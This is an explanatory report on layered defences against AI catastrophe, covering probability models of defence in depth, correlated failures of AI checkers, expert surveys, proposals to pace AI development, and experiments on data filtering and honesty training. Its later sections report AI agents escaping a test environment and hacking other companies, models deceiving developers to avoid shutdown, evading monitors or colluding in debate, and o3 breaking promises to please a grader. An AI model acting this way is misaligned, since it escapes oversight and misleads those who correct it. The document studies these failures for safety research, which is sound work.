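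Other measures are also hard to assign to a single stage. Criminal punishment comes after the harm, but Bernardi and colleagues count it as avoidance because the threat of it deters people beforehand. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries are not crisp and that one activity may help at several stages. For planning, having something that would work at every stage matters more than how each measure is labelled.

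### Multiplying the layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use their three layers to calculate the probability of extinction. A risk causes extinction only if it gets past all of them, so:

P(extinction) = P(origin) × P(global spread | origin) × P(extinction | global spread)

P(origin) is the probability that the risk leads to a catastrophe within some period, such as the years to 2100. The vertical bar means "given that", so the middle factor is the probability that a catastrophe becomes global once it has started.

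Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of starting, a 20 per cent chance of becoming global if it starts, and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone if it becomes global. The probability of extinction is then 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the probability of extinction, to 0.05 per cent.

A cut of one percentage point reduces the probability of extinction more when the factor being cut is smaller. Cutting the last factor from 5 to 4 per cent reduces that probability by a fifth, while cutting the middle factor from 20 to 19 per cent reduces it by only a twentieth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare how many times their budget would let them halve each factor.

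Spreading a large budget over all three layers usually works best, because the cheapest improvements in any layer run out. Suppose the first halving in each layer costs $1 billion and each further halving in the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. With $3 billion, a planner could halve one factor twice, cutting the risk to a quarter, or halve all three factors once, cutting it to an eighth. With only $1 billion, the planner would have to choose a single layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that defence in depth tends to be the best policy only when the total budget is fairly large.

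They also make an exception for nearly hopeless layers. If a large asteroid strikes, the damage will almost certainly be global, so money spent on stopping its spread would be wasted, and planners should pay for deflection and food supplies instead. Someone who thinks people could never recover from an AI takeover could use the same argument to put everything into the earlier layers. The argument would have to be made separately for each pathway, since the probability of failing to recover from an AI-assisted cyberattack is far below 100 per cent.

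### Should the early layers get more?

The advice to spread investment across the three layers applies to preventing extinction. Most people also want to avoid catastrophes that leave survivors, and the layers are not equally useful for that, as the same made-up numbers show.

| Change | A catastrophe starts | It becomes global | It causes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
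| Halve the chance of a start | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Halve the chance of global spread | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Halve the chance of extinction after global spread | 10% | 2% | 0.05% |

Each change reduces the risk of extinction by the same amount, but better prevention also halves the number of catastrophes of every size. Better response halves the number that become global. Better resilience, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term, prevents only the final step from global catastrophe to extinction. If the three changes cost the same, anyone who cares about the survivors as well as extinction should fund prevention first and response second.

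How far this should shift the budget depends on costs and values. Preventing a risk may be much more expensive than preparing for it, especially if prevention needs the agreement of rival states. Someone who believes that extinction would be far worse than any other catastrophe, because it would also rule out all future generations, will care less about the difference between the rows. The argument also isn't a reason to neglect recovery in general. Restoring a community's hospitals and power within days saves lives whether or not extinction was ever likely, and the formula doesn't count that benefit.

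The formula also leaves out how one layer can affect another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that traffic restrictions during a pandemic could slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment. Sometimes one disaster disables the defence against the next. Before the deadliest accident in aviation history, a terrorist attack at one airport caused planes to be diverted to another, which became too congested to use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two planes then collided on its runway.

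### When one cause defeats several layers

Engineers call the most dangerous kind of connection between defences common-cause failure. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". For example, two backup generators will both stop if they run on the same contaminated fuel, however reliable each is in testing.

If one layer of defence fails in 20 per cent of incidents, another fails in 5 per cent, and the failures are independent, both layers fail together in 1 per cent of incidents (20 per cent of 5 per cent).

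Now suppose that 4 per cent of incidents have some feature that defeats both layers, and that these are already included in the 20 and 5 per cent. In the other 96 per cent of incidents, the layers fail independently. The weaker layer fails in a further 16 per cent of all incidents and the stronger one in a further 1 per cent, so both fail in another 16 × 1 ÷ 96, or about 0.17 per cent, of all incidents. In total, the two layers fail together in about 4.2 per cent of incidents, more than four times the 1 per cent obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

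The layer formula remains correct in this case because it uses conditional probabilities. The second layer fails in 5 per cent of all incidents, but in about 21 per cent of those in which the first has already failed. Both layers therefore fail in about 4.2 per cent of incidents (20 per cent of 21 per cent). Someone who tested the second layer separately would measure 5 per cent, and could easily use that figure in the formula by mistake. In the extinction example, this would make a risk of about 0.42 per cent look like 0.1 per cent.

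Shared causes also change which improvements are worth making. If engineers halve the weaker layer's own faults, from 16 to 8 points, its failure rate drops from 20 to 12 per cent. But joint failure falls only from 4.2 to 4.1 per cent, because 4 of those points come from the shared cause. Halving the shared cause instead, from 4 to 2 points, cuts joint failure to about 2.2 per cent.

When US nuclear inspectors find a deficiency in one component, analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission routinely also adjust the estimated probability that the same deficiency has affected the component's backups. In their experience, this possibility often accounts for a substantial part of the added risk. A developer that finds an AI model has fooled one monitor would have the same reason to lower its confidence in similar monitors, even if they have not failed yet.

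A mistaken model of the hazard can also be a common cause of failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes safety at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as a series of barriers that can lower the probability of an initial fault, stop it from spreading or reduce its consequences. In September 2008 an electrical fault there released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, much faster than an earlier risk analysis had assumed for the worst credible incident. Barriers designed around that underestimate could all have been too weak. Sakharov writes the probability of an accident sequence as a product of conditional probabilities, but warns that common causes, feedback and the actions of the protection systems can make a simple product inadequate.

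### Do safety measures for AI fail together?

Nobody has measured how often safeguards against an AI catastrophe would fail together, because none has happened. The available evidence is one theoretical comparison of training methods and several experiments on whether AI models make the same mistakes.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safety techniques, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in 10 per cent of cases, so the last nine add nothing. One technique with a 1 per cent failure rate would then be better than all ten.

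To see which of these extremes is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them. These conditions include a sudden jump in capability, a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and tasks where checking an answer is as hard as producing it. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. One relies on ratings by people, another on ratings by an AI system, and the third on a weaker model supervising a stronger one. According to Dung and Mai, the same five conditions could defeat all three.

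Other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the two collude. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. It does not depend on a second system that could collude, but an already deceptive model might evade it. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering. This would still leave a gap if a model behaved well in training but badly in unfamiliar situations, a problem they think could defeat six of the seven techniques.

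Their results are tentative, as they acknowledge, and not entirely consistent. For example, they mark one technique in their summary table as free of problems with deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may have them. More importantly, their comparison cannot supply the conditional probabilities needed for the layer formula, because two techniques vulnerable to the same condition need not fail on the same occasion. It also covers only methods for training and designing models, not monitoring, emergency plans or stocks of food.

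The experiments do provide numbers on a narrower question, which is how similar AI models' mistakes are. Developers often use one model to check another, which helps only if the checker doesn't share the other model's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities improved, even after accounting for accurate models agreeing more often anyway. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture.

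That second finding suggests an obvious remedy, which is to choose a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 models that judged whether statements were true. They call it false agreement when two models both accept a false statement. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

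False agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The result cannot exceed the error rate of the better model. For layers that fail in 20 and 5 per cent of incidents, the joint failure rate of 4.2 per cent calculated above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36.

That happens to be the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same family when they read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Between families it was 0.26. In the example with two layers, lowering the correlation by that much would reduce joint failure only from about 4.2 to 3.3 per cent, still more than three times the figure for independent layers. The benefit in the experiment was smaller. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per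 cent of false statements, against 8.9 per cent for pairs from different families, and with another way of reading the internal activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they shared a family.

Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared mistakes that people could detect without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same statement with "larger". A model that accepts both has made a mistake. Suppose that two models both accept the false statement in 10 pairs out of 100. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true statement, so an overseer can be sure that they share a mistake. In the other 4, both accept only the false statement, which an overseer who doesn't know the answers can't distinguish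 from agreement on the right one. More consistent models make a larger share of their mistakes in this undetectable way.

All three sets of experiments show that several AI checkers should not count as independent layers. Gorbett and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much information as two independent votes. The experiments tested models on questions with known answers. They did not test models trying to escape control, or any safeguard other than a second model's judgement.

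Very different layers should have fewer weaknesses in common. A hospital's generator does not share a language model's errors, and a stock of food is useful whether or not the developers tested their system properly. This is an argument for response and recovery measures even where they are weaker than the technical safeguards, as long as planners keep them separate in practice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a plan for dealing with a power cut, which nobody should store on a computer. Such separation protects well against accidents, but less well against an attacker, or an AI system acting against people, that knows about the generator and the food and can target them in the same operation.

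## Expert judgement: which measures are thought to work

The formula for layered defences requires probabilities that nobody has measured for AI. Researchers have tried to fill the gap by asking specialists, often with the Delphi method. Members of a Delphi panel answer a questionnaire anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with an eminent colleague. The extra rounds help clear up disagreements that come only from reading a question differently.

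### What 272 experts expect by 2030

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey ran in three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Apart from one general question about their main concerns, the experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri also led the MIT project that collected 831 measures.

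For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how probable each was over the five years to 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, describes each level for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level for any one of the ten. Losses of $100 billion or more than a million deaths would qualify, so the threshold is much lower than Cernev's.

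The experts estimated the probability of catastrophe from each of 24 risks under two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures specific to AI. Under pragmatic mitigation, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The panel's average probability was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the risks under business as usual. Under pragmatic mitigation, it was still above 10 per cent for five risks and at least 5 per cent for all 24.

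| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own behaviour, whereas "weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's. Competitive dynamics are the pressures of a race between developers or states. The other two risks that stayed above 10 per cent were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

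These figures are averages, which can hide disagreement. The average is 10 per cent if ten experts all say 10 per cent, but also if nine say 1 per cent and the tenth says 91. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is, so it would be wrong to say the panel agreed on any number in the table.

### Why the probabilities cannot be added

Eighteen risks of at least 10 per cent each add up to at least 180 per cent, which is impossible as a probability. Adding works only when no two of the events can happen together. For two events A and B, the general rule is:

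P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term matters a lot because the categories overlap. If someone used AI to help make a biological weapon that killed two million people, the event would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics overlap with other categories differently, because a race causes harm mostly by leading a developer to release an unsafe system.

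If 18 independent risks each had a probability of 10 per cent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated, but they did not ask for the probability that at least one would occur, so the survey can't show where between these figures the probability lies, or whether it is higher. For the same reason, nobody can add up the reductions under pragmatic mitigation to find out how much safer the world would be.

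### What the panel expected from mitigation

Average severity on the five-point scale fell by 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the risk. The typical fall of 0.44 is equivalent to an expert moving 44 of their 100 points down one level. The panel expected mitigation to make a real difference but fall far short of removing the danger.

The experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks that started highest: by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment. This does not necessarily mean that these risks are the easiest to reduce. If mitigation halved every risk, a risk of 20 per cent would fall by 10 points and a risk of 10 per cent by only 5, even though both were equally easy to reduce. The experts may also have been thinking of work already under way on some of these dangers.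 The questionnaire could not distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing proportions instead of points removes part of the problem. On this measure, competitive dynamics fell by nearly 60 per cent, dangerous capabilities by about 45 per cent and power centralisation by about 40 per cent. The panel may have thought a race between developers was easier to restrain than a concentration of power. One panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it.

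Even the proportions are hard to interpret, because each expert had to imagine what the mitigation would be. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would bias the answers towards it. Experts may have pictured anything from a few more company tests to a strong new regulator, and some may not have thought to include recovery plans.

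Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and the panel's answers about responsibility give only a hint. The panel assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and several members wrote that it was best to act early, at the source. But Saeri and colleagues note that competition could weaken both developers' precautions and government regulation at the same time, if it tempts developers to cut back on safety and press for weaker rules.

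### Which measures experts prefer

In another RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked experts directly about measures. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, a panel of 24 US-based experts judged how well each of 11 categories of law and policy would encourage behaviour that makes a catastrophe less likely. The study therefore covers only the first of RAND's four dimensions.

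The panel rated most categories of measures as uncertain in both desirability (whether people should want the measure) and feasibility (whether anyone could put it into practice). By the final round, its members had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories.

The panel most favoured incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Romanosky and colleagues suggest strengthening disclosure with safe harbours, which would protect researchers from legal action when they test a company's system in good faith. The panel least favoured mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. It thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues advise decision-makers to start with measures that do not require federal action.

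The measures ranked as most feasible aren't necessarily those that would reduce the risk most. A voluntary standard, for example, is easy to introduce partly because companies can ignore it, and the company that most needs it may do so. Rating feasibility also involves forecasting politics, which can change quickly. Since the panel met, the heads of several large AI companies have asked for binding rules, and the Democrats have won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the Democrats could now pass a bill on AI, though the White House may oppose it. A new panel might well rate mandatory audits as more feasible because of these changes, though the audits would be no better at finding dangerous faults.

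In a separate, more encouraging survey, 76 specialists assessed 27 measures against four systemic risks from general-purpose AI (risks to society as a whole, such as those to critical infrastructure and democratic processes). They considered many of the measures both effective and technically feasible. They gave the highest ratings to pre-release risk assessments, pre-release audits by outsiders, and safety incident reporting combined with the sharing of security information.

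The first two measures lower the likelihood of catastrophe, provided that someone delays or changes the model when an assessment goes badly. Incident reports can support response, by helping others contain an ongoing incident, and can also lower likelihood, by helping them prevent the next one. None of the three helps people recover what they have lost.

The 76 specialists judged whether audits are technically feasible, whereas RAND's panel gave its low rating to audits required by law. The two judgements are compatible, because qualified people can know how to carry out an audit even when a law requiring one has little chance of passing.

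### How far to trust a panel

The results depend on who is on the panel. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. People who choose to answer a long questionnaire about AI risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Most of the panel (79 per cent) came from Europe or North America. The experts also judged only their own subjects, which may particularly concern them. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity, but eighth when the experts could choose their three greatest worries from the whole list.

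Shared assumptions are harder to detect. Specialists in a small field read the same reports and often work together. Elie Alhajjar, one of the three researchers on the RAND study, also co-authored the MIT study, and many of the MIT study's authors served on its panel. Agreement between two panels drawn from the same community is weaker evidence than it looks. Further rounds of a Delphi study can expose a weak argument but cannot correct a mistake that everyone on the panel makes.

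Subject experts are also not necessarily good forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts did. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Much of that gap comes from definitions, since one tournament counted only events with at least 800 million deaths, but some of it could come from differences in judgement.

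Waiting until 2030 will not settle the matter either. Suppose one expert gives a particular catastrophe a 5 per cent chance and another gives it 0.1 per cent, and it does not happen. The first expert gave that outcome a 95 per cent chance and the second 99.9 per cent, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.05 to 1. Weather forecasters can check thousands of forecasts to see whether it rained on a tenth of the days they gave a 10 per cent chance of rain, but nobody can do this for global catastrophes.

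A Delphi study is better at showing where and why experts disagree than at estimating probabilities. Saeri and colleagues found that disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk was mostly about facts, which further research could establish, while disagreement about who is responsible was mostly about values. Planners can use these findings even if they don't trust any of the probability estimates.

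### Slowing the development of AI

Assessing proposals to slow down AI development has to rely even more on judgement. Researchers can test an audit on one model, but they cannot compare a slowed AI industry with one running at full speed, because there is only one AI industry.

RAND's 2024 review listed a pause in AI development as a way to lower the likelihood of catastrophe. Pacing would let development continue, but more slowly. Either could also help with disrupting mechanisms and with response and recovery, because the extra time could go into better defences for hospitals and power grids as well as safer models. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that pacing might be necessary to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Axios'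 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its model training because of the incident.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted more than 1,200 signatories the day after publication, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories asked only for preparations that would make a later slowdown possible, not for an immediate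 one.

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones. The other is the OpenAI incident. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That could be a catastrophe by the MIT study's standard.

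Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause were of little use, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent them on making AI systems behave as intended. The case for pacing rests mainly on this informed guess about how fast safety research would progress.

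The September plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. The evaluators are there partly to check that companies keep their promises. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace.

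### The November proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he also suggested that the government should be able to block the training or release of a model. Several of these elements resemble the compulsory measures that RAND's panel had found least promising.

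The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The wait is a safeguard against sudden acceleration more than a way to slow present progress. If each generation of models had to help build the next, and AI eventually did this work almost instantly, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. The effect is smaller at today's slower pace. If a new generation takes 180 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8 per cent and a 90-day wait by at most 50 per cent. The actual delay would be shorter, because staff and older models could keep working in the meantime.

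On the same day, OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on these limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

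Such a limit needs a measure of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki has suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n words that actually came next, then:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The measure is simple and would allow comparisons between companies, as long as they all used the same text and units. But a limit on perplexity alone would not restrict some kinds of progress, because a developer can make a model much better at long tasks, through further training or better tools, without improving its prediction of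 text.

### Objections to pacing

Axios describes the competing companies that would have to slow down as being in a prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but each gains by going a little faster, whatever the others do. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and Anthropic adopted 14, which is the kind of gap one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma is also why Amodei asks for government support, since some kinds of agreement between competitors would be legally difficult without it.

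Governments face a similar problem with one another. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to hold safety talks with China while keeping export controls. The same worry applies less strongly to pacing. A country that is further ahead can slow down for longer without being overtaken, but a slowdown could use up its lead.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that the proposal came from the head of the company then leading the race. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also distrusts the companies' motives but draws the opposite conclusion about regulation. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", or rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Compulsory audits and evaluators could burden a small company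 more than a rich one. That is a reason to apply the rules only to the most capable models and to have someone other than the companies write them, but it has no bearing on whether a slower pace would be safer.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful. That reason is too weak for catastrophes, because no company can pay out more than it owns. A firm worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion in damage could cover at most a tenth of the cost. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want regulation in addition to liability.

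Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's plan asks for too little. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company sets a good example and its rivals copy it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate", and that its own race towards superintelligence leads other companies to race too. A company could set a good example from second place. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, a delay of a few weeks only postpones the danger.

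The benefit of a delay depends partly on how people use it. Anthropic put off the main training of its next model from November to January and moved staff to security work. The Straits Times reports that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. These fixes are useful, but their number doesn't show how much the risk of a catastrophe fell or how many the company would have made anyway.

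## Experiments on safer models and human oversight

Researchers can train the same model twice, changing one thing the second time, such as the training data, and measure the difference. Companies can also pay people to attack a safety filter, and psychologists can plant errors in AI advice to see who notices them. These experiments give firmer numbers than an expert panel can, but they measure events much smaller than a catastrophe, and researchers can't experiment on the AI industry as a whole.

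### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text, a small part of which could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers can train the finished model to refuse questions about weapons, but it still has the knowledge. If they publish the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can remove the refusals with a little more training. Earlier safeguards of this kind failed within at most several hundred steps of extra training, each a small update to the weights.

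In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left dangerous text out of the training data from the start. They trained several models of the same size, one on all the text and the others on filtered versions. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of those in the main phase of training. A milder filter used a small AI model to identify some harmless documents among them and keep those.

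A model could score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology just by picking the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, though their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

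The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text removed from their original training data. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to undo the filter costs less than $100. Good training material may be a bigger obstacle, since the dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

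Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes such material, partly addressed this problem. None of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood every combined attack.

Maiwald and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers often publish the weights of such models, which could be misused to help design new pathogens. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest, on a correlation scale, at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For the filtered models, the difference was only 0.071. On other proteins, both kinds improved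 with size by about 0.23.

Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability, for less than $80 even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect much larger models better, though the team trained each model only once. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and developers may also have to control access to the models or the data.

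A filter of this kind probably stops a curious amateur but only delays a well-organised group. It matters most for models with published weights, because a company that keeps the weights private can also refuse to let strangers retrain them. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid.

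### Training models not to deceive

To change a model's habits, developers have to show it good behavior or punish bad behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tried the first approach. The researchers suspected that models learn how an AI system is supposed to behave partly from stories and articles about AI, many of which describe systems that lie or seize power. They trained four models that differed only in how much of this material they saw, then asked each what an AI assistant would do in thousands of written scenarios. Each scenario offered an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as deceiving the developers to avoid a shutdown.

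The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action in 45 per cent of cases. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31 per cent. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1 per cent of the training data, lowered it to 9 per cent. These documents were based on the same scenarios used in the test, so the model had trained on material related to the test. On separate scenarios with no matching documents, the rate still fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

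The advantage remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When both models were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with the good examples. The good examples reduced general ability by at most four percentage points on average. But choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task in which deception is rewarded.

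Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, worked on that harder problem. An agent often gets its reward for a result that looks good, while nobody checks how it got there. In their method, a second model reads the agent's whole record and tries to expose any deception, and a third checks the accusation. The agent's payoff is then:

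Payoff = R − λV

R is the reward for the apparent result, V is the score for a proven accusation, and λ sets how heavily V counts. Deception has a lower expected score than honesty once the expected penalty is larger than the gain. For example, if a false report earns 5 points more than an honest one and the monitor can prove half of the false reports, the penalty has to exceed 10 points. Li and colleagues proved that with a large enough penalty and a perfect checker, the agent's best strategy is to be honest. The result also holds with an imperfect checker if its errors are small enough that a wrong accusation never scores better than a right one.

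In a role-playing test, the method was 26 per cent better at reducing deception than the strongest method Li and colleagues compared it with. It also worked when the monitor was noticeably less capable than the agent. This is encouraging because people will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. However, all the agents were small models doing tasks such as searching for facts and shopping on a simulated website.

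Results from other attempts are mixed. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), agents had a reason to mislead simulated customers, and the researchers checked that the agents knew the truth. Training on honest answers reduced deception by a statistically significant amount, but the researchers tried it on only a few models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained to have a good character. Lying on factual questions fell at first, then returned almost to its original rate after a later stage of the same training. In a simulated workplace, two of the three models also took harmful actions more often than the original model, in 9.6 and 6.5 per cent of runs against 2.4 per cent.

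The result also depends on how strongly the test encourages deception. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models on three kinds of task, once under neutral conditions and once with some inducement to deceive. The inducement raised deception by about 42 percentage points on average, and models that were honest under neutral conditions did not necessarily stay honest. Results on one kind of task also did not predict results on another. Under inducement, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 81 per cent of tool-use tasks and 22 per cent of coding tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 36 and 68 per cent. A fall from 45 to 9 per cent in one test therefore does not establish a general reduction in dishonesty. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also reports that common remedies can hide bad behaviour, which then reappears in particular contexts.

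### Models that follow the grader

A model may behave well because it has adopted its developers' aims or because it has learned what earns a high score, and the two look the same in ordinary tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

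The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken, if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
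|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even against the wishes of the company's leadership. The results in the column for a grader that rewards honesty are just as worrying. The later version broke fewer promises there than the earlier one, so an evaluator known to reward honesty would have judged the later version safer.

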